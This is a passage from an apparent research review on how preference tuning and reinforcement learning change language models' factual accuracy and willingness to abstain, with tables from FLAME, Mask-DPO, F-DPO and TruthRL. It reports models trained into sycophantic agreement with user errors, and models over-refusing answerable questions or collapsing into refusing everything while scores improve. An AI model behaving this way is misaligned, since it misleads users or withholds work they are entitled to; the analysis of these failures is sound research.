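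*Epistemic Traps* (2026) formally models this situation and treats it as widely recognised that reward models often score polished falsehoods above plainer truths. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured a related bias toward jargon. In 2,500 of the comparisons used to train their reward models, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54% of the time when only one answer had it. The trained reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon test pairs. A slight bias in the labels may therefore become stronger in the reward model.

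Preference tuning can similarly teach a model to agree with a user's mistake. Suppose a user writes, "The bridge opened in 1913, didn't it?" The model samples one answer that corrects the year to 1931 and one that agrees with the user. If the judge prefers the agreeable answer, training makes the correction less likely. The model may still answer 1931 to a neutral question, in which case the error appears only when the user suggests a wrong year.

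The strength of this bias depends on the judge. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, the commercial models preferred the more flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people and close to that for the four reward models. The risk is therefore greatest when developers use a general language model to label preference pairs. The tests changed the tone of answers, not their facts, and the researchers didn't train a language model on the biased preferences. The results therefore show an incentive to agree, but not how many factual errors it causes.

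### FLAME: more helpful and less accurate

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, measured factual errors after both SFT and DPO. They began with biographies by Llama 2 7B, using 500 people for training and 183 others for testing. They expected that more accurate training texts would produce a more accurate model, so they had the base model write some of the biographies with passages from Wikipedia in its prompt. FactScore, which splits a text into single statements and checks them against Wikipedia, gave these results:

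| Training | Correct statements per biography | Wrong statements | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| None, but with Wikipedia passages in the prompt | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4% |
| SFT on the model's own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| SFT on biographies written with Wikipedia | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FactScore | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
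| DPO with Wikipedia-based biographies chosen and its own rejected | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

SFT on the more accurate biographies made the model slightly less accurate. DPO reduced accuracy much more, producing 11 more wrong statements per biography than the matching SFT model. The chosen biographies contained details the model hadn't learned, and they consistently differed from the rejected ones in that their writer had access to documents. The model seems to have learned to write that way about new people, even though it had no documents to draw on. This doesn't contradict the knowledge-editing experiments in which preference pairs taught new facts, because those experiments trained the model intensively on each fact and then tested it on the same fact.

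Lin and colleagues then turned to general instructions and a larger model, Llama 2 70B. They ran SFT on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant (OASST1), a dataset that Becker and colleagues also used. To make preference pairs, they had the SFT model write four answers to each of about 20,000 additional prompts and rate its own answers. The rating scale awards points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none specifically for correctness.

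After ordinary DPO on these pairs, the model won 72.9% of comparisons with the SFT model on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, and its answers there became 64% longer. The judge was a version of GPT-4, and such judges tend to favour longer answers, so the win rate may overstate the improvement. In biographies, the model added 3.5 correct statements and 8.2 wrong ones.

FLAME changes both the SFT and DPO stages. The SFT model sorts the prompts by whether they need facts. For those that do, SFT uses the base model's own answers instead of human-written ones. The DPO stage keeps the pairs ranked for helpfulness and adds about 4,200 pairs ranked by the share of each answer's statements that Wikipedia supports. In the table below, Alpaca Fact contains the factual questions from AlpacaEval, and FAVA is a separate set of factual questions.

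| Model | Wins against ordinary DPO | Correct / wrong per biography | Biography score | Alpaca Fact score | FAVA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with five examples | – | 15.3 / 13.5 | 53.1% | – | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 27.1% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 44.7% | 38.6% | 54.4% |
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 50.0% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 42.3% | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| Ordinary SFT, DPO for factuality only | 40.8% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 47.1% | 48.2% | 57.9% |
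| FLAME, SFT stage only | 29.1% | 19.9 / 19.5 | 49.5% | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| FLAME, both stages | 51.2% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 47.9% | 48.7% | 58.9% |

FLAME produced more correct statements and fewer wrong ones than ordinary SFT and DPO, and it followed instructions equally well. Most of its gain on biographies came from the SFT stage, since that stage followed by ordinary DPO already reached 46.3%. Becker and colleagues saw no such benefit in a smaller model, so the benefit may depend on the model.

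FLAME's DPO stage still added nine wrong statements per biography, and no tuned model matched the base model's score. Ordinary DPO was less harmful on Alpaca Fact, where it added slightly more correct statements than wrong ones and raised the score. Many people in the biography test are obscure, so the model probably had fewer reliable facts left to add about them.

There is little sign that FLAME changed what the model had stored. Lin and colleagues report MMLU accuracy of 69.3% after ordinary tuning and 69.1% after FLAME. In their examples, the model wrote less about a little-known actress but still gave a full account of a famous actor. Some of FAVA's questions come from Open Assistant, the source of the SFT examples, and Lin and colleagues describe no check for overlap.

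### Ranking answers by truth

FLAME's factuality pairs follow a method from *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). They sampled several answers to each prompt from a model, scored each answer for truth, and ran DPO on pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen answer. In one version, the scores came from FactScore. In the other, which needed no reference text, they turned each claim into a question, asked the model that question 20 times, and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer as a measure of confidence.

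Mask-DPO, from Gu and colleagues, deals with false sentences in a mostly correct chosen answer by leaving them out of the loss. With g(s) for the gain of a sentence s, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{correct}(y_w)} g(s) \;-\; \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{wrong}(y_l)} g(s)\Big]\Big)$$

This method raises the probability of only the correct sentences in the chosen answer and lowers the probability of only the wrong sentences in the rejected answer. It also prevents the damage that DPO does when it penalizes correct content in the rejected answer.

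F-DPO, from Chaduvula and colleagues, uses one label per answer, factual or not. If the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. It then changes the loss to

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l) - \lambda\,\delta\,]\big)$$

where δ is 1 if only the chosen answer is factual and 0 otherwise. With λ = 100, the value in the main experiments, the push towards the chosen answer stays near full strength until the gap between the gains approaches 100, whereas in ordinary DPO it starts to fade at once.

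These methods can lower the error rate by making a model state more correct facts, state fewer facts, or hedge. The table gives counts before and after tuning, where the papers report them.

| Method and test | Correct statements | Wrong statements | Were the test facts held out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian, FactScore labels, biographies by Llama 2 7B | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 | Yes, 59 people not in training |
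| Tian, confidence labels, same test | 12.2 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 2.1 | Yes |
| Mask-DPO, 177 factual questions | 461 → 548 | 476 → 161 | Yes, no shared topics |
| Mask-DPO, biographies | 16.8 → 12.2 | 31.6 → 15.2 | Yes, no shared questions |
| F-DPO, held-out preference data | Not reported | Not reported | Separate prompts, but no reported check for shared facts |

The clearest increase in correct statements came from Tian and colleagues' version with FactScore labels, which also reduced wrong statements. Both results held for both models they trained, on biographies and on medical questions. Human raters checked one model's biographies and found that accuracy rose from 58% to 85%. The training pairs were about other people, so the model must have already had the extra facts rather than learned them from DPO. The tuned models also wrote in a more direct and less conversational style, which leaves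 more room for facts. With confidence labels, the improvement on biographies came entirely from fewer wrong statements. Tian and colleagues don't report how often the models hedged or declined to answer.

Mask-DPO's effect on factual accuracy depends on the test. The counts for the 177 questions come from the same checker that labelled the training pairs. By FactScore's count, correct statements per answer stayed almost the same, at 5.9, while wrong ones fell from 21.3 to 18.6. On biographies, the model improved by saying less, with 28% fewer correct statements and 52% fewer wrong ones. The paper does not measure hedging.

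Gu and colleagues argue that the training changed the model's stored knowledge, not just which answers it tends to give. They sampled up to 256 answers per question from the original and tuned models and kept each model's most factual one. If tuning only made good answers more frequent, the original model should have caught up with enough samples. The tuned model led by 23 points with one sample and still led by 13 with 256. But the original model did close part of the gap, and the score is the share of correct sentences, so a model that writes shorter, safer answers can keep its lead without storing more knowledge.

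### What the F-DPO score measures

F-DPO cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate, the share of answers with a factuality score below 5 out of 10, from 42.4% to 8.4%. Ordinary DPO lowered it only to 30.2%, and raised the rate in five of the other six models, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B.

 F-DPO beat ordinary DPO in all seven models, although the smallest Gemma model still did slightly worse than before any tuning.

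Swapping the misordered pairs accounts for little of the improvement in Qwen3-8B. Swapping alone, with ordinary DPO, lowered the rate from 0.302 to 0.280, while changing the loss alone lowered it to 0.150. In Qwen2.5-14B, the two changes helped about equally.

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and graded the test, so the model could have learned GPT-4o-mini's preferences, although its scores agreed well with human ratings in a sample. The scores also cover more than facts. In two published examples, GPT-4o-mini gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that went along with an illegal or evasive request, and a high score to one that refused or urged caution. Some of the fall in the "hallucination rate" may therefore reflect safer behaviour.

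The improvement in Qwen3-8B didn't carry over to AlpacaEval, where its rate rose from 0.017 before tuning to 0.030 after F-DPO. The original model's answers on the held-out data were rated unhelpful 49% of the time, compared with 4% on AlpacaEval, so factual errors are probably not the only reason for its poor starting score.

Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that F-DPO makes answers more cautious and concise, but they don't report answer length or the number of hedges. Their best evidence that F-DPO changes more than style comes from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where a model can't raise its score by saying less. Qwen2.5-14B chose the true answer 50.0% of the time before tuning, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

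All these results come from DPO on fixed pairs, but reinforcement learning on the model's own answers has similar weaknesses. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, points out that GRPO's single reward per response is too coarse when only a small part of the response is false. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that models trained to avoid false statements learned to include less information in their answers, and it added countermeasures to preserve quality.

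### Loss, labels and answer source

The same algorithm can make a model more or less accurate, so blaming "the alignment algorithm" for an error is too vague. Three parts of the training can each be at fault: the loss, the labels that rank the answers, and the source of the answers. Some of the experiments changed mainly one of them:

| Part changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Gu and colleagues: ordinary DPO, then sentence masking | 68.4% → 77.5% of sentences correct |
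| Labels | Chaduvula and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B: ordinary DPO, then misordered pairs swapped | Hallucination rate 0.080 → 0.036 |
| Answer source | Gu and colleagues: the model's own answers, then chosen answers written with documents | 77.5% → 39.4% of sentences correct |

In the Sydney example, the error comes from the label. The loss works correctly, and the model could have written both answers itself. In Lin and colleagues' pilot, the labels were mostly right, since the biographies written with Wikipedia were more accurate, but the answers contained facts the model hadn't learned. Gu and colleagues saw the same effect. When the chosen answers were based on documents, the model wrote almost twice as many correct sentences as before tuning, but also almost three times as many wrong ones. When the answers came from another model without documents, 59.4% of sentences were correct, up from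 49.2% before tuning but far below the result with the model's own answers.

Ordinary DPO can reinforce a false sentence in a mostly true paragraph, even when the label is right for the paragraph as a whole and the model wrote the answer itself. The loss causes this error. Masking the false sentence fixes it only if a checker has labelled each sentence, so improving the loss often requires better labels too.

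Developers can therefore keep DPO and remove much of the harm by ranking the model's own answers for truth as well as helpfulness. Which part matters most will vary with the data. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the choice of answers made a 38-point difference and the mask made a 9-point difference, but no study here varied all three parts together.

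## If the fact is missing, can preference tuning teach the model to say so?

The model can correct a wrong answer about the bridge by giving the right year or by replying "I don't know." It may not have learned the right year, but most models can already write "I don't know," and that reply works for every bridge. Preference tuning can therefore teach abstention without adding any facts, as long as the model sometimes abstains when sampled or the preference pairs include abstentions.

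The hard part is teaching the model when to abstain, because a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors but is useless.

### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)\,p - \lambda$$

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only if

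$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trace this rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

With λ = 0, the threshold is zero. A model with a 3% chance of guessing the bridge's opening year gains 0.03 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it should always guess. With λ = 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 60% likely to be right should abstain, because answering would score 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average. If it is 90% likely to be right, answering would score +0.6 on average, so it should answer. If the year is missing, a tiny penalty is enough to make abstaining the better choice, because a 3% chance falls below the threshold once λ exceeds about 0.03.

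A correctness reward is the case λ = 0, which is why abstention disappeared in the experiments that used one.

GRPO applies the threshold by comparing answers within a group. If c of the G sampled answers are right, w are wrong and the rest are abstentions, the mean reward is (c − λw)/G. An abstention has a reward of 0, so its advantage is positive when the mean is negative, that is, when c/(c + w) is below λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, training makes abstention more likely whenever the wrong answers outnumber the right ones.

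### Do tests encourage guessing?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this rule to explain why models still state falsehoods confidently after years of work on the problem. The first part of their explanation concerns pretraining and facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a base model's probabilities are well calibrated, its error rate on such facts should be at least about the share that appear only once in the training data. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

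The second part concerns later training, when developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, most of which use λ = 0. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and penalizing wrong answers by t/(1 − t), which is the rule above solved for λ. A target of 75% gives a penalty of 3, although the paper lists it as 2.

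There are several objections to this account:

- The link between benchmarks and errors is an argument about incentives, and the paper has no experiment in which new scoring rules led to more truthful models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the paper, concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.
- *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) holds that some hallucination is unavoidable and that grading only amplifies it. Kalai and colleagues had already answered earlier claims of this kind by pointing out that a model could answer from a fixed database and otherwise say "I don't know". That is true, but a general-purpose model has to estimate what it knows, and the estimate can be wrong.
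- The result about birthdays describes facts that are missing or barely present in the training data. In the leading models that Calderon and colleagues tested, most errors about Wikipedia facts were recall failures. The argument about guessing still applies to those.
- The theory treats an answer as right, wrong or an abstention. A biography with one wrong date therefore counts the same as one with twenty, a limitation that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

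Changing a benchmark would at most influence what developers reward. Other researchers have tested changing the reward directly.

### Rewarding abstention

*TruthRL* uses GRPO with λ = 1, so the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. The researchers trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and compared this reward with three alternatives. One was ordinary SFT on the true answers. Another, R-Tuning, first drew 256 answers to each training question. Where none was right, it replaced the true answer with "I don't know" before SFT. The third was reinforcement learning with a correctness reward. These are the percentages on CRAG test questions, without any documents to consult:

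| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| SFT | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 |
| Correctness reward | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 30.6 | 48.1 | 21.3 |
| SFT | 24.3 | 75.7 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 14.5 | 21.9 | 63.6 |
| Correctness reward | 35.3 | 64.5 | 0.2 |
| TruthRL | 24.9 | 8.7 | 66.4 |

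TruthRL removed almost two thirds of Llama's wrong answers and lowered its share of correct answers by 1.4 percentage points. Random refusals would have done much worse. If Llama had withheld answers at random until it abstained on 45% of the questions, it would have answered about 26% of all questions correctly and 29% wrongly.

The more relevant comparison is with training on a correctness reward. Relative to that, TruthRL reduced Llama's correct answers by 4 points and its wrong answers by 41, and reduced Qwen's by 10 and 56. Under the scoring rule, TruthRL is the better choice for Llama if a wrong answer does more than a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good, and for Qwen if it does more than about a fifth as much.

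The paper's headline result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from a different test in which Llama could read retrieved documents. Correct answers in that test rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without documents, correct answers fell slightly in both models, as we would expect if the training taught them when to abstain but added no facts.

*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) tries to improve a model's self-knowledge without using any correct answers. The model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible, then judges each task eight times. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority. After 30 rounds, accuracy on a test of whether the model's judgements are consistent rose from 34% to 43% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 39% to 48% for Qwen2.5 7B. The 28% gain in the abstract is relative and corresponds to Llama's 9-percentage-point gain.

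This is weak evidence about missing facts. The reward measures agreement, so a model that is consistently wrong about its abilities gets the maximum reward. The paper doesn't report how many questions the models answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined. Its external test used 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions and reported F1, which combines how many of the unanswerable questions a model flags with how many of the questions it flags are unanswerable. Llama's score rose from 56% to 63%. With the usual F1 calculation, a model that called every question unanswerable would score 67%.

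### What the model must already have

To abstain on the right questions, a model needs some internal signal of whether it knows the answer. Such signals exist before any training on abstention. The TruthRL researchers sampled several answers from Llama before their own training and took a majority vote. As they increased the number of samples, the vote produced fewer wrong answers, more correct ones and more abstentions.

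In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked how much training adds to these signals. Their alternative leaves the model unchanged and withholds an answer whenever a separate confidence measure is too low. They tried several measures, including the probability of the answer, a probe of the hidden states, and semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning.

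A fair comparison needs the same number of abstentions, so they set each threshold to match TruthRL's abstention rate. They then split the change in wrong answers into two parts:

$$W_{\text{after}} = W_{\text{before}} - (\text{errors fixed} - \text{right answers broken}) - \text{errors withheld}$$

The term in brackets measures how much better the model answers, and the last term measures how well it chooses which answers to withhold. Across three models and three sets of questions, an average of 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions fell on questions that the starting model had got wrong. The figure was 84.6% with semantic entropy and no training, and 59.5% with answer probability. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

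That suggests training the model only for correct answers and applying the threshold afterwards. Averaging Zhang and colleagues' results over the nine combinations of model and question set gives these percentages, with a probe as the confidence measure in both threshold methods:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with threshold | 39.5 | 16.3 | 44.2 |
| TruthRL | 42.2 | 13.7 | 44.2 |
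| Correctness reward, then threshold | 42.4 | 13.5 | 44.2 |

Preference tuning can teach a model to abstain, but in these tests it chose when to abstain only about as well as a good check outside the model. Outside checks have their own drawbacks, since semantic entropy needs several samples per question and a probe needs answers already marked right or wrong.

Training with correctness rewards can also weaken a model's uncertainty signal. In Llama, answer probability and semantic entropy often became less reliable after this training, but a probe refitted to the trained model was less affected.

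### Unfamiliar topics and other kinds of question

TruthRL trained its models only on CRAG, then tested them on three other collections. HotpotQA and MuSiQue contain questions that require combining several facts. The last column gives the share of attempted questions that the model answered correctly.

| Test, without documents | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
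| Llama, Natural Questions | 43.9 → 43.8 | 49.2 → 30.9 | 6.9 → 25.3 | 47% → 59% |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 34.0 → 33.2 | 53.9 → 18.9 | 12.1 → 47.9 | 39% → 64% |
| Llama, MuSiQue | 10.5 → 8.2 | 64.7 → 16.0 | 24.8 → 75.8 | 14% → 34% |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 27.7 → 23.5 | 60.1 → 25.0 | 12.2 → 51.5 | 32% → 48% |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 24.6 → 22.5 | 60.7 → 12.7 | 14.7 → 64.8 | 29% → 64% |
| Qwen, MuSiQue | 7.9 → 3.6 | 76.7 → 5.3 | 15.4 → 91.1 | 9% → 40% |

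The habit carried over to all three, but the accuracy of the signal carried over less well. With λ = 1, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 50%, so well over half of its answers should be correct. On MuSiQue, only 34% and 40% of the two models' answers were correct, so both still answered many questions they should have declined.

All of these tests use facts of general interest, so they provide little evidence about specialist fields. They also cover only one reason to abstain. *TIAR* (2026), which adjusts the reward for abstaining during GRPO, covers others. Its models and the versions it compared them with abstained on 96 to 100% of questions with no known answer, 66 to 76% of questions whose answers had gone out of date, and only 46 to 47% of questions with a false premise, such as asking why a bridge closed when it never did. Learning to recognise a missing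 fact, such as a year, doesn't seem to teach a model to notice a false premise. Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes for correctness transfer poorly between tasks is consistent with this.

Training a model to imitate refusals through SFT can fail badly outside the training domain. On the GSM8K maths problems, the original model in the TruthRL paper solved 83% and declined fewer than 1%. The version trained with R-Tuning solved 2.4%, got 6.4% wrong and declined 91.3%. The version trained with TruthRL solved 84.6%, got 12.7% wrong and declined 2.7%. R-Tuning's labels are based on which facts the model lacked before training, but the model seems to have learned to refuse almost any question unlike its training examples.

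### When training goes too far

The threshold rule describes the best policy, which training may not reach. Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained with this reward drifts towards refusing everything.

Suppose 80% of the training questions are about bridges, of which the model gets 10% right, and 20% are about capitals, of which it gets 90% right. With λ = 1, answering everything scores −0.48 on average. The ideal model would stop answering questions about bridges and keep answering those about capitals. But if both depend on the same tendency to answer, training lowers that tendency and the model stops answering questions about capitals too.

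The KL penalty might be expected to pull the model back. If the model answers with probability σ(v), however, the gradients of both the reward and the penalty contain the factor

$$\sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\,\big(1 - \sigma(v)\big)$$

This factor approaches zero as the model stops answering, so both forces weaken. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.48 towards 0, so the training curve appears to show improvement. In Che and colleagues' experiments, language models stopped answering within ten training steps, even on questions they could demonstrably still solve.

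GRPO can also cancel the effect of λ, because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. If only one answer in a group of eight isn't an abstention, that answer gets an advantage of +2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. In such groups, a developer who sets λ = 3 to get a threshold of 75% would in effect be training for a threshold of 50%.

Collapse isn't inevitable. Before training, Llama and Qwen both gave more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG, so answering every question lost points, yet after TruthRL they still answered 55% and 34% of the questions, respectively. The proof assumes that all questions share a simple, bounded measure of confidence, but an ordinary language model can probably tell questions apart in more ways than that.

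Controlling how often a trained model abstains is still difficult. If right answers earn +1, wrong answers earn −1 and abstaining earns a, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should give thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. In TruthRL's test with retrieved documents, models trained with these rewards abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of the questions. Correct answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% and then 50.5%, and wrong ones from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that this reward directly controls abstention. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained the models with the same three rewards, the abstention rate varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases, and not always in the expected direction.

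*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a paper on models that search for information, changes the reward during training whenever the model refuses too often or too rarely. Che and colleagues instead recommend that the model always answer and state its confidence. Training rewards correct answers and also scores the stated confidence c with 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, the developer sets the confidence threshold below which the system abstains, and can change it without retraining.

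### How a score can hide refusals

The hallucination rate is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. A refusal doesn't count as wrong, so a model can lower its rate by refusing at random. R-Tuning cut Qwen's rate on CRAG from 48.1% to 21.9%, but the share of its answers that were correct rose only from 39% to 40%, so a user had hardly more reason to trust an answer. SFT had also made the model's answers worse, so the model may have been better at choosing which questions to refuse than this comparison suggests.

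A score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, as TruthRL's "truthfulness" score does, can rise even when the model gives fewer correct answers. Qwen's score on MuSiQue rose from −68.8 to −1.7 while its correct answers fell by more than half. A model that refused every question would have scored higher, at 0. Scores for long texts have a similar weakness if they count only the claims a model makes. Recall Rewrite, for example, raised the share of supported claims in biographies while halving the number of true ones.

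Researchers can detect over-refusal more easily by also asking the original model every question that the tuned model declines. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the original model had correctly answered about 16% of the questions that TruthRL declined. Some of these refusals are unavoidable, because a model with a 40% chance of being right on each of 100 questions should decline them all if λ is 1, even though it would have got 40 right. The 16% indicates excessive caution only if most of it comes from questions that the model could answer reliably.

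A plain refusal can also leave out useful information the model has. The model might have low confidence in any particular year but high confidence that the bridge opened in the 1930s, and a reward that recognises only right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" doesn't encourage it to give the decade. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards more informative refusals, though for questions that can't be answered from the information given. It trains a 3-billion-parameter model with rewards for abstaining on these questions and for correctly explaining what is missing. The paper reports that the trained model abstains and explains better than the base model while keeping strong performance on answerable questions.

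## How can one tell whether the data or the alignment step caused an error?

When a model answers 1913 instead of 1931, a developer can look for the cause in five ways, listed roughly in order of increasing effort: test the model's earlier checkpoints, sample many answers, ask the question in other forms, search the training data, and retrain with one thing changed. The first four narrow down the possible causes, which is often enough to choose a repair, but only retraining can show that one of them caused the error.

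### Ask every checkpoint

A developer can compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, by asking the base model, the SFT model and the preference-tuned model the bridge question. If the answer is right in one model and wrong in the next, the training stage between them is the most likely cause. If the base model already gets the year wrong, the later stages probably didn't cause the error, though they didn't correct it either.

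Each checkpoint needs a prompt that suits it. A base model may continue a bare question with more questions, so it needs a few worked examples to show the format, while a tuned model needs the chat format used in its training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a model that had been further trained to specialise in code. After answering a question about a US president, the model could continue with program code that sometimes contained more answers, which made its actual answer hard to identify.

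Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models with their own starting checkpoints, one question at a time, because a model that forgets one president and learns another keeps the same average score. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with peaks in culture and general knowledge, and larger models forgot less. For training on reasoning, they pooled SFT and reinforcement learning, so their results don't separate the effects of the two.

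This kind of test requires a developer who publishes the intermediate checkpoints, as the Allen Institute for AI does for Olmo 3. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that all the models in that family first go through SFT on reasoning examples, and that the ordinary chat models then get a second round of SFT. Anyone testing a chat model therefore has to compare it with the checkpoint from its own branch.

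*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) used the Olmo 3 checkpoints to trace a different weakness: the model gives made-up statistics in a source about as much weight as sound ones. On a scale where zero means no distinction, the model scored 0.02 after both SFT and DPO, and 0.05 and 0.06 after two rounds of reinforcement learning. The weakness was already present after SFT, so preference tuning didn't create it. It is unclear whether SFT did, because the comparison leaves out the base model.

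A single answer per checkpoint isn't enough to tell which stage caused an error. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly before a training stage and the same chance after it, then on average 24% of such questions will go from right to wrong between two single samples, even though the model's accuracy on them hasn't changed.

### Draw many answers

Repeated sampling replaces "right" and "wrong" with a rate. Suppose the model answers the bridge question n times and never gives 1931. If its true chance of giving that year is p, n misses in a row have a probability of $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

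$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Attempts without a right answer | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A model that gives the right year about once in 43 attempts could still score 0 out of 128. At that rate, a reinforcement learning run that samples the question 64 times has a 78% chance of finding at least one right answer to reward. *Beyond Reasoning*, which sorted its questions using 128 samples, therefore treats the count of right answers as a measure of how easily the model produces a fact, not as proof that the model has or hasn't stored it.

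Even 1,000 wrong answers to a question don't establish whether the data or the alignment step caused the error. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues' probe still ranked the true answer first in about one in six such cases.

Correct answers can also be lucky guesses. A model that guesses evenly among 100 plausible years will hit 1931 at least once in 128 attempts 72% of the time, so one or two right answers are weak evidence that it knows the date. It would get five or more right only about 1% of the time. Real guesses aren't even, since a model may favour the 1930s for any bridge, so a simple control is to ask the same question about invented bridges with similar names. If 1931 comes up just as often for those, the right answers about the real bridge were luck.

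### Ask in other forms

A low rate of correct answers to the plain question could mean either that the model lacks the fact or that it fails to recall it. To find out which, the developer can use the tests that Calderon and colleagues built for Wikipedia facts. The model first continues the opening of a document that gives the year, cut off just before the year appears. It then answers rephrased and reversed questions, followed by multiple-choice ones. The passage itself might give the answer away, so the developer also needs to test it with the bridge's name replaced by an invented one. If the model still fills in 1931, it is guessing from the context.

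Running the passage test on every checkpoint is worthwhile because a fact that seems to have vanished during tuning may only have become harder to retrieve. Zhang and colleagues compared the hidden states of base models and reasoning models on the same texts. The states remained very similar for statements such as "Code 57.95 refers to urinary catheter replacement" but diverged for the corresponding questions. Later training seems to have changed how the models process a question more than how they represent the fact, so a tuned model that answers the question wrongly may still complete the statement correctly.

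Multiple choice is the most forgiving test, and the easiest to pass by luck. If a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses evenly among k options on the rest, the share it really knows is

$$a_{\text{true}} = \frac{k\,a - 1}{k - 1}$$

where a is its accuracy. With four options, 25% correct means no knowledge, and 62.5% correct means that the model knows half the answers.

Comparing two checkpoints by multiple choice needs a further correction, because a lucky guess before training followed by an unlucky one afterwards looks like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of such flips as

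$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{pre}}}{k - 1}\,\big(1 - a_{\text{post}}\big)$$

and subtract it from the observed share. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% with four options, and no wrong answer becomes right, the formula takes 2 points off the observed 10 and leaves 8 (the paper's own example puts the result at about 6).

This correction is probably too small. It treats a lucky guess before training and a wrong answer afterwards as independent, but a model mostly guesses on the same questions both times. If a model with 80% accuracy guesses on exactly the same questions before and after, 5% of all its answers will change from right to wrong without any loss of knowledge, while the formula subtracts only 1.3 percentage points. Asking each question many times, with the options reshuffled each time, avoids most of the problem.

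### Ignorance, or error despite knowledge?

Simhi and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of testing to sort errors in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They asked three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered each question six times after a neutral prompt with three worked examples. If it never gave the right answer, they counted the error as ignorance. If it was right all six times, they asked again with a different prompt and counted a wrong answer as an error despite knowledge.

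The changes to the prompt often looked harmless. One version asked for truthful and accurate answers, another imitated the way different people might ask, and a third told a story about two students taking a test. Llama 3.1 8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the neutral prompt, but switched to the Arctic fox when asked to be truthful and meticulously accurate. These three versions made the models fail on 4 to 14% of the questions they had answered perfectly, and a prompt containing three false answers to other questions made them fail on 11 to 24%.

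The base model and the tuned model get different prompts, and a change of prompt alone can make a model miss a good share of the questions it otherwise answers correctly. A developer comparing checkpoints should therefore try several prompts at each stage before attributing an error to training.

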